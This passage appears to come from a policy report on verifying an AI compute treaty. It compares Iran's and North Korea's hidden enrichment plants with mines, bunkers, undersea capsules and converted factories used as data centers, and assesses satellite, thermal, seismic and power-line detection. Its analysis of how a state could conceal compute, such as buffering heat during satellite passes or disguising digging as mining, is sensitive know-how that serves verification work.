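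A state could still copy the method that worked at Yongbyon by converting the inside of an old factory and leaving its exterior almost unchanged. But a data center with much compute would need far more power than an enrichment hall. A data center limited to Kangson's estimated 180 kilowatts could run fewer than 200 H100-equivalents, while the draft treaty's first-day search starts with clusters above 10,000.

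## Iran's enrichment plants under soil and rock

North Korea put its centrifuges in ordinary buildings, whereas Iran put most of its own underground. A state may bury a plant to keep others from noticing the site, to hide what is inside a known site, or to protect the equipment from attack. Iran built its Natanz plant in an open pit and then covered it. It secretly dug its Fordow plant into a mountain. It announced a third complex, under a peak analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, in the year digging began.

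### A pit at Natanz

Around 2000, Iranian builders began digging a pit in the desert near Natanz, about 225 kilometres south of Tehran. They built two concrete halls in it, each roughly 190 by 170 metres, and had covered both with soil by about 2004. Either hall could have held the reference facility. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003) describes a plan for more than 50,000 centrifuges, with about 1,000 others in a pilot plant nearby.

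Digging a pit is a simple way to build underground, but until the halls are covered with soil, anyone with a satellite image can measure them. According to an Iranian opposition group, Iran disguised the project as work against the spread of deserts and managed it through a front company. That cover story might explain trucks and diggers on a dry plain, but it would not explain two underground halls of three hectares each.

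The National Council of Resistance of Iran revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. Iran Watch's *Iran at a Nuclear Crossroads* recounts that the group wrongly called it a factory for reactor fuel, and that the IAEA worked out during the autumn that it was an enrichment plant, using commercial images and information from member states. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security used the group's information to decide which images to buy. In December, *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) showed the site to the public for the first time.

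Natanz escaped public notice for about two years, but some governments and their intelligence services probably knew of it sooner. Arms Control Wonk (2006) argues that the opposition group only passed on second-hand information, and cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that a handful of IAEA staff had checked data on the site against commercial images. A remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, seems to date the first tip to about June 2002, two months before the group spoke. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence had supplied the group's evidence.

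The IAEA's inspection system focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. To find undeclared sites, inspectors still depend on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them.

Iran may not have broken the rules by keeping quiet. The original reporting rule, Code 3.1, normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material reached a new plant to report it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2003) concluded that Iran's silence about Natanz was not a violation if Iran had put no nuclear material through the machines there. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it.

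An agreement on AI would need the stricter version of the reporting rule for underground sites. If notice were due 180 days before a site began operating, a builder as fast as xAI, which took 122 days in Memphis, would have to report a surface site before starting work. But a state digging a cavern could work for years before it had to report the site.

ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003, and for most of the next 22 years inspectors had a good idea of what the plant contained. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and on 22 June American bombers dropped two GBU-57s on Natanz. Each weighs 13.6 tonnes and can reportedly pass through 60 metres of ground before exploding. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso laid an image of the damage over an older one that showed where the halls were before soil hid them, and found that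 the bombs had probably gone straight into a hall.

By early September 2025, Iranian crews had scattered at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack. Albright and colleagues took this as evidence that the plant was not running, since a working plant would have needed them.

### Fordow's tunnels

At Fordow, near Qom, Iranian crews dug into a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base, so the halls were never open to the sky. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) gives the plant's reported depth as at least 80 metres. Iran declared that it planned about 3,000 centrifuges there in 16 cascades, roughly 6 percent of the number planned for Natanz.

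Commercial images show construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. They could not show its purpose, because a tunnel on a military base might lead to a missile store or a command post. According to press accounts, Western intelligence agencies became suspicious in about 2006, partly because Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, a mistake Syria avoided at al-Kibar. American officials later said they had watched the site for several years and that several independent sources, which they did not identify, had given them high confidence that it was for enrichment.

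On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France made the site public. American officials believed Iran had sent the letter because it had learned that the site was no longer secret. When inspectors walked through the tunnels in late October, they found no centrifuges installed. Iran began enriching there about two years later.

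Fordow's size was part of the dispute over its purpose. Iran's early centrifuges had a capacity of roughly one SWU a year each, so the plant's 3,000 machines would have provided about 3,000 SWU a year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000, so Fordow would have taken over 30 years to enrich one year's fuel. The same capacity could make about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, and several times as much from uranium that Natanz had already enriched. Iran replied that Fordow was a small reserve plant, meant to keep enrichment going if someone bombed Natanz, and the plant's size is consistent with that explanation too.

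Once inspectors had access to Fordow, outsiders knew far more about it than any camera above it could record. In early 2023 the IAEA complained that Iran had changed how it made highly enriched uranium there without giving notice. The head of Iran's nuclear agency called this incorrect and said an inspector had made a mistake, according to Crisis Group. The dispute was over connections between cascades, which nobody could have seen from outside the mountain.

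The halls were too deep for even the largest American bomb to reach through solid rock, so in June 2025 the planners aimed at the ventilation shafts. Bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s in pairs, with the second bomb of each pair following the first into its hole. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) reports that Iran had strengthened the shafts with concrete pads beforehand. American intelligence assessments from that July indicated that the buried halls had collapsed despite the pads, according to Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site*, which cites the Washington Post. By November 2025 Iranian crews had filled in the bomb holes but had not cleared the soil from the tunnel entrances.

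A buried data center would have the same weakness to a greater degree. The reference facility gives off hundreds of times as much heat as a centrifuge hall, so it would need much larger air shafts or water pipes. Both analysts and bomb planners would look for them.

### Pickaxe Mountain before and after the strikes

In July 2020 an explosion, probably Israeli sabotage, destroyed an above-ground centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. Two months later Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear program, announced a replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz" (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*). Iran therefore did not try to hide the existence of the new complex. It lies two kilometres south of the old plant, and Albright's institute has followed it in satellite images since work began in late 2020.

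The complex has four tunnel entrances, two on the east side and two on the west. Each is six metres wide and eight metres high, according to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. In 2023, experts at the James Martin Center, a research institute in California, used the size of the spoil piles and other satellite data to estimate that the halls were 80 to 100 metres underground. Others think they could be deeper.

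CSIS raises a strong objection to estimating depth from spoil, the rock that tunnellers remove. The volume of spoil shows roughly how much space has been dug out, after allowing for broken rock taking up about half as much room again as solid rock. It does not show whether the tunnels slope down, because a sloping tunnel produces as much spoil as a level one. A better method, described by Noon Post, is to compare the height of the entrances with the height of the ridge, but this gives the thickness of the rock above the tunnels only if they are level. Outsiders also disagree about the type of rock, which CSIS calls granite and Scientific American calls andesite.

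Neither Israel nor the United States visibly attacked the mountain in June 2025, perhaps because the halls were not yet in use. Over the following months, Iranian crews completed a wall around the base of the mountain, began a second fence behind it and piled rock over extensions of the tunnel entrances. CSIS reports that excavation sped up between June and September, but Albright and colleagues saw no acceleration in those months. CSIS's radar record shows fairly little change across the site from April 2024 to January 2026, apart from some work in late 2025, so any increase was probably modest.

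Activity at the site increased in 2026. In February, satellite images showed crews pouring concrete over entrance extensions and pushing earth over the entrances, which The Jerusalem Post described as a rush to protect the site from an expected attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in WHMI's *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*, a strike, presumably by Israel, hit a vehicle outside the complex in early March. Attacks that month also damaged the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz.

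CSIS compared six years of radar and optical images to identify the kind of work under way. Bare desert appears dark in radar images, while walls, paved roads and vehicles appear bright. During the first phase, up to April 2024, the images showed a lot of freshly exposed soil, consistent with digging and road building. In 2026 the radar echoes grew stronger along every road while the area of bare soil shrank. Sharper images from July and August showed paved roads, raised and hardened entrances, and crews flattening or removing the spoil. CSIS concluded that the main work had probably moved from excavation to building inside the mountain.

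Work continued during a truce that began on 17 June, in which Iran had promised to maintain the status quo of its nuclear program. Fighting resumed on 7 July. On 26 November President Trump said that the United States would "absolutely" strike Pickaxe Mountain if it attacked Iran again, but that the United States had seen no "real activity" there recently (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). No public report up to then had described a strike on the tunnels themselves.

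### A known tunnel with unknown contents

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the 2025 war. Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) report in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* that Iran told the IAEA in 2021 that it intended to carry out nuclear activities there, but has told the agency nothing about the site's purpose since. Trump commented, "They may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*).

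CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim. It saw only construction vehicles and no extra security inside the perimeter, which suggests that the complex could not yet enrich uranium. Albright's institute also judged that the complex was not operating. But neither finding rules out centrifuges stored in the tunnels, since stored centrifuges need no power or staff.

The claim is hard to test because nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges the country has. In February 2021, the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Albright's institute concluded that the 2025 strikes had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed machines, though it does not know how many more Iran had built but never installed. An inspector of AI data centers would have the same problem without records of how many chips a country had received.

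Iran built a smaller tunnel complex near Pickaxe Mountain in 2007, never said what it was for and apparently left it idle for more than a decade. A satellite image from 18 June 2025, during the war but before the American strikes, shows a truck leaving the area. In August crews laid thick concrete slabs over the entrances, and by the end of the month dirt blocked at least the lower one. By November cement, soil and rock covered the slabs. Albright and colleagues suspect Iran may have moved enriched uranium there from Natanz, and think the crews may have covered the entrances to keep out bombs, inspectors or both.

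Just before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. One truck could have carried it all. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in centrifuges, it would fill about 130 litres, although safe storage would spread it over many small containers. The IAEA has been unable to verify where any of it is since June 2025.

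On 12 June 2025, Iran declared to the IAEA a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, about 120 kilometres to the south. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network under a nearby mountain. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iranian crews have since buried two of the network's three entrances and put up barriers in front of the third, apparently to stop cruise missiles.

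### Iran's case for burial and its critics

Iran has an understandable security reason for burying its enrichment plants, since saboteurs or bombers have hit nearly every important part of the program. It told the IAEA in 2009 that it had chosen Fordow because of military threats against Natanz, and it began Pickaxe Mountain after an attack on an above-ground building. *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, claims that the complex is too deep for available weapons to reach. CSIS partly agrees, but notes that an attacker could collapse the entrances instead.

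Iran also has a legal argument, since the IAEA's member states have resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the United Nations Charter. In February 2026 Iran wrote to the agency that war and the threat of war had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran had stopped applying the stricter reporting rule five years earlier, and Pickaxe Mountain is not among the 22 nuclear facilities it has declared.

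The IAEA answers that a state can never suspend its inspection agreement, and that the stricter rule still binds Iran. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. FDD (2026), an American think tank critical of Iran, argues that digging at Pickaxe Mountain during the June truce broke Iran's promise to keep its program as it was.

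The dates also weaken Iran's account. Iran hid Natanz before anyone had bombed its enrichment plants, and work at Fordow began years before 2007, when Iran says it gave the site to its nuclear agency. Documents that Israel took from an archive in Tehran in 2018 link the original Fordow tunnels to a plan to produce weapons-grade uranium, though Iran disputes the archive.

Fear of attack justifies digging but does not by itself justify secrecy, because rock protects a plant just as well when inspectors are allowed inside. Fordow operated under inspection for over a decade. Iran's best reply is that anything inspectors learn about the layout could help an attacker. CSIS suspects that the planners of the Fordow strike had detailed drawings, although no public evidence shows that these came from inspectors. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, notes that the strikes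 damaged the inspection system as well as the plants. In September 2025, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, correctly said that satellite images could not settle what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain, but his government was keeping out the inspectors who could have settled it.

### Three aims, three sites

Iran had the least success with the first aim, and burial has worked best at hiding contents.

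| Site | Escaping notice | Hiding the contents | Surviving attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About two years, until mid-2002 | Until autumn 2002, and partly again since June 2025 | Failed against the first heavy bombs, in June 2025 |
| Fordow | About four years from intelligence agencies, seven from the public | Until 2009, and partly again since June 2025 | Failed in June 2025, through the ventilation shafts |
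| Pickaxe Mountain | Not attempted | Since 2020 | No known strike on the tunnels by late November 2026 |

The dates for Fordow count from the first construction visible in images, and intelligence agencies may have noticed the site earlier than officials have admitted. The second period of secrecy at Natanz and Fordow began only because the war drove inspectors out. The inspectors had a detailed record of both plants up to that point, but they have never had one for Pickaxe Mountain.

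Escaping notice has probably become harder since 2002. In late November 2026, Albright's institute described a new tunnel site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, less than a year after visible work began there in December 2025. Images from 24 November showed at least four active tunnel entrances, checkpoints and a wall. Outsiders did not know what the site was for. The institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while another analyst thought it looked like a missile base.

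## Data centers in mines, bunkers and the sea

AI data centers are harder to put inside a mountain than centrifuges because they need much more power. Still, several companies already run data centers in old mines, bunkers and tunnels for security and cheap cooling. They do so openly, so outsiders can compare what is hidden underground with what has to stay outside.

### Lefdal and Guizhou

Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. It lies 60 metres below sea level and 700 metres inside the mountain, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025). Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes six levels with 75 chambers, up to 120,000 square metres of usable floor space and a 1,300-metre spiral access road. Each data hall is a separate building inside the mine and provides 10 to 15 megawatts, so 10 to 15 halls could hold the reference facility.

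The mine is well short of that today. 3i Infrastructure, an investor that agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, counted 37 megawatts operating and another 43 under contract and construction. BeBeez reported in December 2025 that 80 megawatts were in use, but that equals the sum of 3i's two figures, so it probably included capacity that customers had only booked.

Seawater from the fjord cools a separate freshwater circuit that serves the halls. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* lists the seawater at 8 °C. Twelve heat exchangers on the main level can each remove 7.5 megawatts of heat, for a total of 90 megawatts. The system doesn't evaporate water, so the site needs no cooling towers. Electricity comes from the regional 132-kilovolt grid. The company put the transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain to keep out people and drones, according to Datacenter Forum.

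An analyst who estimates power by counting fans and transformers would have almost nothing to count at Lefdal. "We're hidden," its chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, told a reporter, who was also told that no neighbour had ever complained. Only a tunnel entrance, some traffic, the water connection and a high-voltage supply remain outside. The two grid connections can each expand to 200 megawatts. A disused mine needs hardly any power, so a supply of that size would be the best reason to investigate the site.

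The Chinese company Tencent put part of its Qixing data center inside a hill in the south-western province of Guizhou. The site covers about 470,000 square metres, of which just over 30,000 are in tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). It has room for 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them underground. If each used 300 to 500 watts, as an ordinary server does, the underground part would draw 15 to 25 megawatts.

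China Daily writes that greenery makes Tencent's site in Guizhou look like natural caves from a distance. The site would be much easier to recognise from above, because more than nine-tenths of its area is outside the tunnels. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes five entrances about 15 metres high, which were shown on state television. Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the site needs no day-to-day operating staff. That is plausible for servers that store data, but a cluster training a large model needs technicians at all hours.

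Intacture, a 5-megawatt data center in the Italian Alps, shares the San Romedio mine with a company that still extracts dolomite there. It sits 100 metres below the surface in dry rock at a constant 12 °C (Madgula, 2025, *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps*). Trucks, power lines and heaps of rock all have an ordinary explanation at a working mine. Teague and colleagues expect a state to disguise the construction of an underground data center as mining or civil engineering.

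Commercial projects also leave public records. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a former military site inside a mountain that now has six server halls and draws seawater from 100 metres down in a fjord. The municipality had to rezone the land and commission an assessment of landslides, wildlife and views. A secret state project would leave no such records, so verifiers couldn't rely on the kind of permits that Epoch AI uses.

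### After the drone strikes

In 2026, drones struck several facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The strikes led the industry to discuss putting data centers underground, according to Miller (2026) in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. Miller writes that burial is expensive and does not work everywhere, and that most such projects reuse caves, mines and military shelters. The Swedish company Bahnhof, for instance, runs servers in a 1943 civil defence bunker 30 metres below Stockholm and is converting a second wartime bunker in Gothenburg.

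Lefdal's managers, by contrast, say building in their mine costs 40 to 50 percent as much as building above ground. Both views can be true, because miners had already removed the rock at Lefdal.

ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that two American companies, Traysar and Armada, want to bury modular AI data centers in newly dug sites for the US military, using a truck-mounted drilling rig. Armada makes the modules, and its largest model is 10 megawatts. The companies plan to explore the idea together and have not announced a working site.

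The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, has proposed a still larger design. It claims that the underground site could support 1,000 megawatts of computing on 30 acres (about 12 hectares) without grid electricity or municipal water. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes these as design targets that nobody has tested in the field. Such a site would have to release about eight kilowatts of heat per square metre of land, roughly eight times the power of full sunlight. Burial might make it quieter and less ugly, but it would be one of the hottest places in any thermal image unless water carried the heat away.

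The strikes give states a fresh reason to bury the data centers they declare, and inspectors would then need access underground.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing could conceal a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), though nobody has found any chips there. The complex covers about six square kilometres and shows signs of underground construction, according to Financial Times reporting that Webster cites. Its official purpose would explain the guards and secrecy, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat.

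Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, reports "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, but describes the search as preliminary and non-specialist. Webster adds that a Chinese government running such a program would hide the evidence. That is true, but the same argument would fit any large military site. The lake is the weakest part of the idea. Still water loses roughly 40 extra watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so 150 megawatts of heat would leave a lake of one square kilometre almost four degrees warmer than its neighbours. Even Landsat 8, with its coarse thermal pixels, could measure that difference.

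### Why rock cannot absorb the heat

A mountain looks like an enormous store for heat. In a year the reference facility releases

150 megawatts × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁵ joules.

It takes about 2.2 million joules to warm a cubic metre of rock by one degree. If the rock is to warm by no more than 10 °C, the volume needed is

4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2.2 × 10⁶ × 10) ≈ 215 million cubic metres,

which is a cube 600 metres on each side. Many mountains are bigger than that, but the heat cannot reach most of the rock in time. Heat flow underground obeys the diffusion equation, as the National Academies note, so the distance it travels grows only with the square root of time:

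distance ≈ √(thermal diffusivity × time).

With a typical diffusivity for hard rock of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, the distance after a year is about six metres.

If the servers stood in two kilometres of tunnels 10 metres wide and 5 metres high, the floors, walls and ceilings would have a total area of 60,000 square metres. The first six metres of rock behind them would contain about 360,000 cubic metres, less than 0.2 percent of the volume needed to absorb the heat. If the operator let the tunnel walls get 30 °C warmer than the mountain, the rock would absorb about 8 megawatts at the end of the first day and 0.4 megawatts after a year. The operator would then have to remove the other 149.6 megawatts another way.

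Water in a flooded mine would hold more heat, but a million cubic metres would last only about three days, because each day's output warms 310,000 cubic metres by 10 °C. Storing ten minutes' output at the same temperature rise would take about 2,000 cubic metres, less than an Olympic swimming pool. An operator could therefore store heat during a single satellite pass, but not for a whole training run.

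The heat must leave by air or water. If air left the tunnels 20 °C warmer than it entered, the fans would have to move about 6,200 cubic metres a second. At 10 metres a second, that would take 620 square metres of exhaust openings, equal to five tunnels the size of Lefdal's access road, and the same area again for incoming air. Such openings would be easy to see and, as at Fordow, the obvious place to aim a bomb. Cooling with water would need only a pipe about one and a half metres wide, so a fjord, or a river like the one at Krasnoyarsk-26, is very useful for a site inside a mountain.

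Heat from a hall 100 metres down would take roughly three centuries to reach the surface by conduction through rock, so the hillside above the servers would look normal in a thermal image. Analysts should instead study the tunnel mouths, the ventilation shafts and the nearest water.

### How much rock comes out

A state that has no suitable mine must dig and then dispose of the excavated rock. Tencent's tunnels can be used to roughly estimate how much rock that involves. They have 30,000 square metres of floor on two levels, so they cover about 15,000 square metres of ground. If they are 15 metres high throughout, like their entrances, the crews removed about 225,000 cubic metres of solid rock.

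The table compares this with two other volumes. It uses the earlier estimate from floor area for the reference facility, the same allowance for loosened rock as before, and an assumed load of 30 tonnes per truck.

| Excavation | Solid rock (m³) | Loose spoil (m³) | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facility, server halls only | 100,000 | 150,000 | 9,000 |
| Lefdal's spiral access road | 155,000 | 230,000 | 14,000 |
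| Tencent's tunnels | 225,000 | 340,000 | 20,000 |

The road at Lefdal, 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high, takes up more space than all the server halls of the reference facility would. An estimate based only on floor area is therefore too low. A real site would also have access tunnels, transformer halls and pump rooms, and might produce two or three times as much spoil. Even the minimum of 150,000 cubic metres, piled five metres deep, would cover three hectares, or 300 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, and fresh rock usually differs in color from the ground around it.

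The cost of digging would not stop a state. Excavating the halls would cost $50 million at a generous estimate of $500 per cubic metre. A hundred thousand chips at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, fifty times as much.

Excavated rock doesn't reveal a data center built in an existing mine. The rock at Lefdal was removed years before the first server arrived, and dolomite from San Romedio goes to makers of glass and ceramics. The Boyers site in Pennsylvania, where the company Iron Mountain keeps a data center and a huge archive, was a limestone mine from 1902 until the early 1950s. Verifiers would do well to list large, dry mines near high-capacity power lines and deep or flowing water before an agreement begins, and to photograph their entrances regularly. Few mines meet all of those conditions, so the list should be much shorter than a list of warehouses.

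### Sensors for underground sites

Once a suspicious entrance is on the list, analysts need to learn what lies behind it. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (1999), Happer, Cornwall and colleagues reviewed the available methods for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Electronics have improved since then, but rock still weakens vibrations and hides gravity signals.

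| Method | What it measures | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophones | Vibration from machines | About 200–600 m in rock, 20–60 m in soil, at the highest useful frequencies | Must stand close to the site |
| Airborne magnetic sensors | Current in power lines | Lines buried up to 100 m deep | Locate the cable, not its user |
| Electromagnetic mapping | Changes in the ground's conductivity | About three tunnel diameters | Groundwater; closely spaced detectors |
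| Gravity gradiometry | Missing mass | About 29 tunnel radii | Deep tunnels; low flights |
| Radar interferometry | Sinking of the surface | From orbit | Shallow tunnels in soft ground only |
| Heat shimmer | Warm air from vents | Several kilometres, from the ground | Very difficult from overhead |

Geophones are simple instruments that record ground vibration. Three can locate a machine by triangulation, and more are better, especially if they surround it. A tunnel-boring machine is the easiest machine to detect. One running at a megawatt 50 metres down produced clear signals at the surface, but elevators and fans are much quieter. The reference facility's water pumps might also need about a megawatt, if they pushed 3.6 cubic metres a second against 30 metres of height and friction, but little of that would reach the rock because pumps do not grind against it as a boring machine does.

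A laser can measure vibration without anyone visiting the site. Happer and colleagues thought this method was promising for exposed surfaces such as exhaust stacks, but impractical for bare ground more than a fraction of a kilometre away. In daytime turbulence, the laser's noise was 50 to 60 decibels higher than a geophone's.

Gravity instruments can detect a cavity by its missing mass. A gradiometer, which measures how gravity changes from one point to the next, could detect a tunnel 10 metres across and 45 metres down from an aircraft 100 metres above the ground. By the same formula, a tunnel 15 metres across could be detected through at most about 220 metres of rock and air combined. Tencent's hill is 100 metres high, so a low flight might reveal the tunnels inside it. Lefdal's chambers, deep inside a mountain, would be far out of range.

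Radar satellites can measure how far the ground sinks above a new tunnel. Over one tunnel, 4.25 metres wide and 13 metres down in English clay, the surface sank by 2.2 centimetres in 23 days and 8 centimetres in 504 days, which is enough for radar to detect. The ground sinks most over shallow tunnels in soil, so radar would be more useful for finding a covered pit than a hall in granite.

Power lines look like the most useful target for finding a data center. An airborne magnetic sensor could have traced a buried cable like the one at Tarmiya. Small sensors attached to a line can record the current hour by hour, and distortions in the waveform give hints about the equipment. Since nearly all the electricity becomes heat, analysts could also use the current to estimate how much cooling to look for. The difficulty is access, because the sensor has to be within about 100 metres of the line.

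From 1974 to 1990, hundreds of South Korean and American personnel searched for North Korean tunnels under the border and found four. Defectors said that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. The searchers had drilling rigs, seismic sensors and free access to their own side of the border. Happer and colleagues attribute the finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and say the instruments mostly helped pin down locations that someone had already described. North Korean crews also timed artillery practice to cover the sound of blasting.

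Those tunnels were only a few metres wide and needed neither high-voltage power nor cooling. A large data center would be easier to find because it is bigger and needs both. It would also stay in one place, so searchers could leave instruments around it for months. Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities* shows a 2004 DARPA prototype that did this with networked acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic sensors. If an agreement let inspectors install such a network at a suspected site, they would avoid the hardest problem in the JASON study, which was placing sensors close enough without the owner's knowledge.

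### Under the sea

Seawater could cool a data center and, once it was running, hide it from optical and radar satellites. In September 2026 Teague and colleagues published a study of whether a state could hide the reference facility underwater. They found that power and cooling were feasible, and that repairs and construction would be the main difficulties.

Existing underwater data centers are tiny. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. It used 240 kilowatts, about a six-hundredth of what the reference facility needs. Fewer than one percent of the servers failed, an eighth of the usual rate on land, probably because the capsule contained nitrogen rather than air and had no people inside to bump the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates two capsules off the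 island of Hainan, each with roughly 400 servers. Highlander's newer site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, but part of it is above the water.

Teague and colleagues assume that a site of 150 to 200 megawatts would use 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each. No independently verified underwater capsule has used that much power. Spaced 15 to 30 metres apart, the capsules would occupy between 1.7 and 9 hectares of seabed. Submarine cables already carry far more than 200 megawatts. Connecting the chips is harder, because the optical cables between racks and the first layer of switches reach only about 50 metres.

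Repairs are harder still. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, each of 75 capsules would have a fault about every day and a half. Crews cannot open a capsule on the seabed, so they have to lift it. Subsea Cloud, an American vendor, says this takes 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has tested that claim at scale. Even if only one fault in ten needed a technician, crews would have to raise almost five capsules a day. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause severe delays. Natick's low failure rate is only partly reassuring, since nitrogen does not prevent the optical faults that affect large clusters.

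The study is pessimistic about finding the site by its heat. In a current,

surface warming = heat ÷ (4.0 × 10⁶ × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing),

with heat in watts, distances in metres and speed in metres per second. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and mixing through the top 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming to 0.3 °C. Natural variation is at least that large, and most coastal currents are faster. Calm water is different. With 150 megawatts, a width of 300 metres and almost no current, the surface would warm by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when warm water stays in a shallow upper layer.

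Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. But that plant can generate about 5,900 megawatts of electricity and roughly twice as much waste heat, and it released the warm water at the surface. Teague and colleagues also doubt that HotSat-2 would help, because its infrared band cannot measure the sea's absolute temperature. That objection may be too strong for a plume near the shore, where an analyst only needs to see that one patch is warmer than the water around it.

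Sound carries farther than heat. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the mains, 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone could pick up the whole site from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away. That range is uncertain because the estimate of the site's loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, and a single offshore wind turbine may be louder than the whole data center. Inspectors would need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm what was there, and the agreement would have to permit it.

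An undersea data center is easier to detect while it is being built. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill in making pressure-resistant hulls as the capsules do, and the paper assumes that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a large site needs. Analysts could track these ships by transponder or radar, but they could still miss a cable laid before the agreement took effect, or one that seemed to serve an offshore wind farm. They could also detect the site later, because repair ships would have to keep returning to the same patch of sea.

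## Data centers in converted factories and industrial sites

xAI turned a vacant Memphis factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux into a working data center, named Colossus, in about four months. Digging a cavern takes years, and an undersea site needs specialised ships. The Federation of American Scientists thinks an analyst might not recognise the main hall on its own. The walls and roof were already there, as at the old fuel factory in Yongbyon, but xAI had to put so much equipment outside that anyone with the address could follow the work.

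### Four months in Memphis

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project six weeks later, on 5 June. The first 100,000 chips were running by 2 September, 131 days after construction began. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk giving a slightly lower count: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days."

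xAI then doubled the site to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI reports that 200,000 chips were not running until February 2025, 168 days after the first stage. xAI may have counted to the day the chips were installed rather than the day they were all running.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment | Power supply and cooling outside |
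|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 | New road only |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 megawatts | Gas turbines and batteries |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 megawatts | Second substation almost connected by 6 March |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 megawatts | County permit for 15 turbines |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 megawatts | Some chillers gone, cooling towers going in |
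| 11 February 2026 | 276,000 | 340 megawatts | Cooling towers only, third substation connected |

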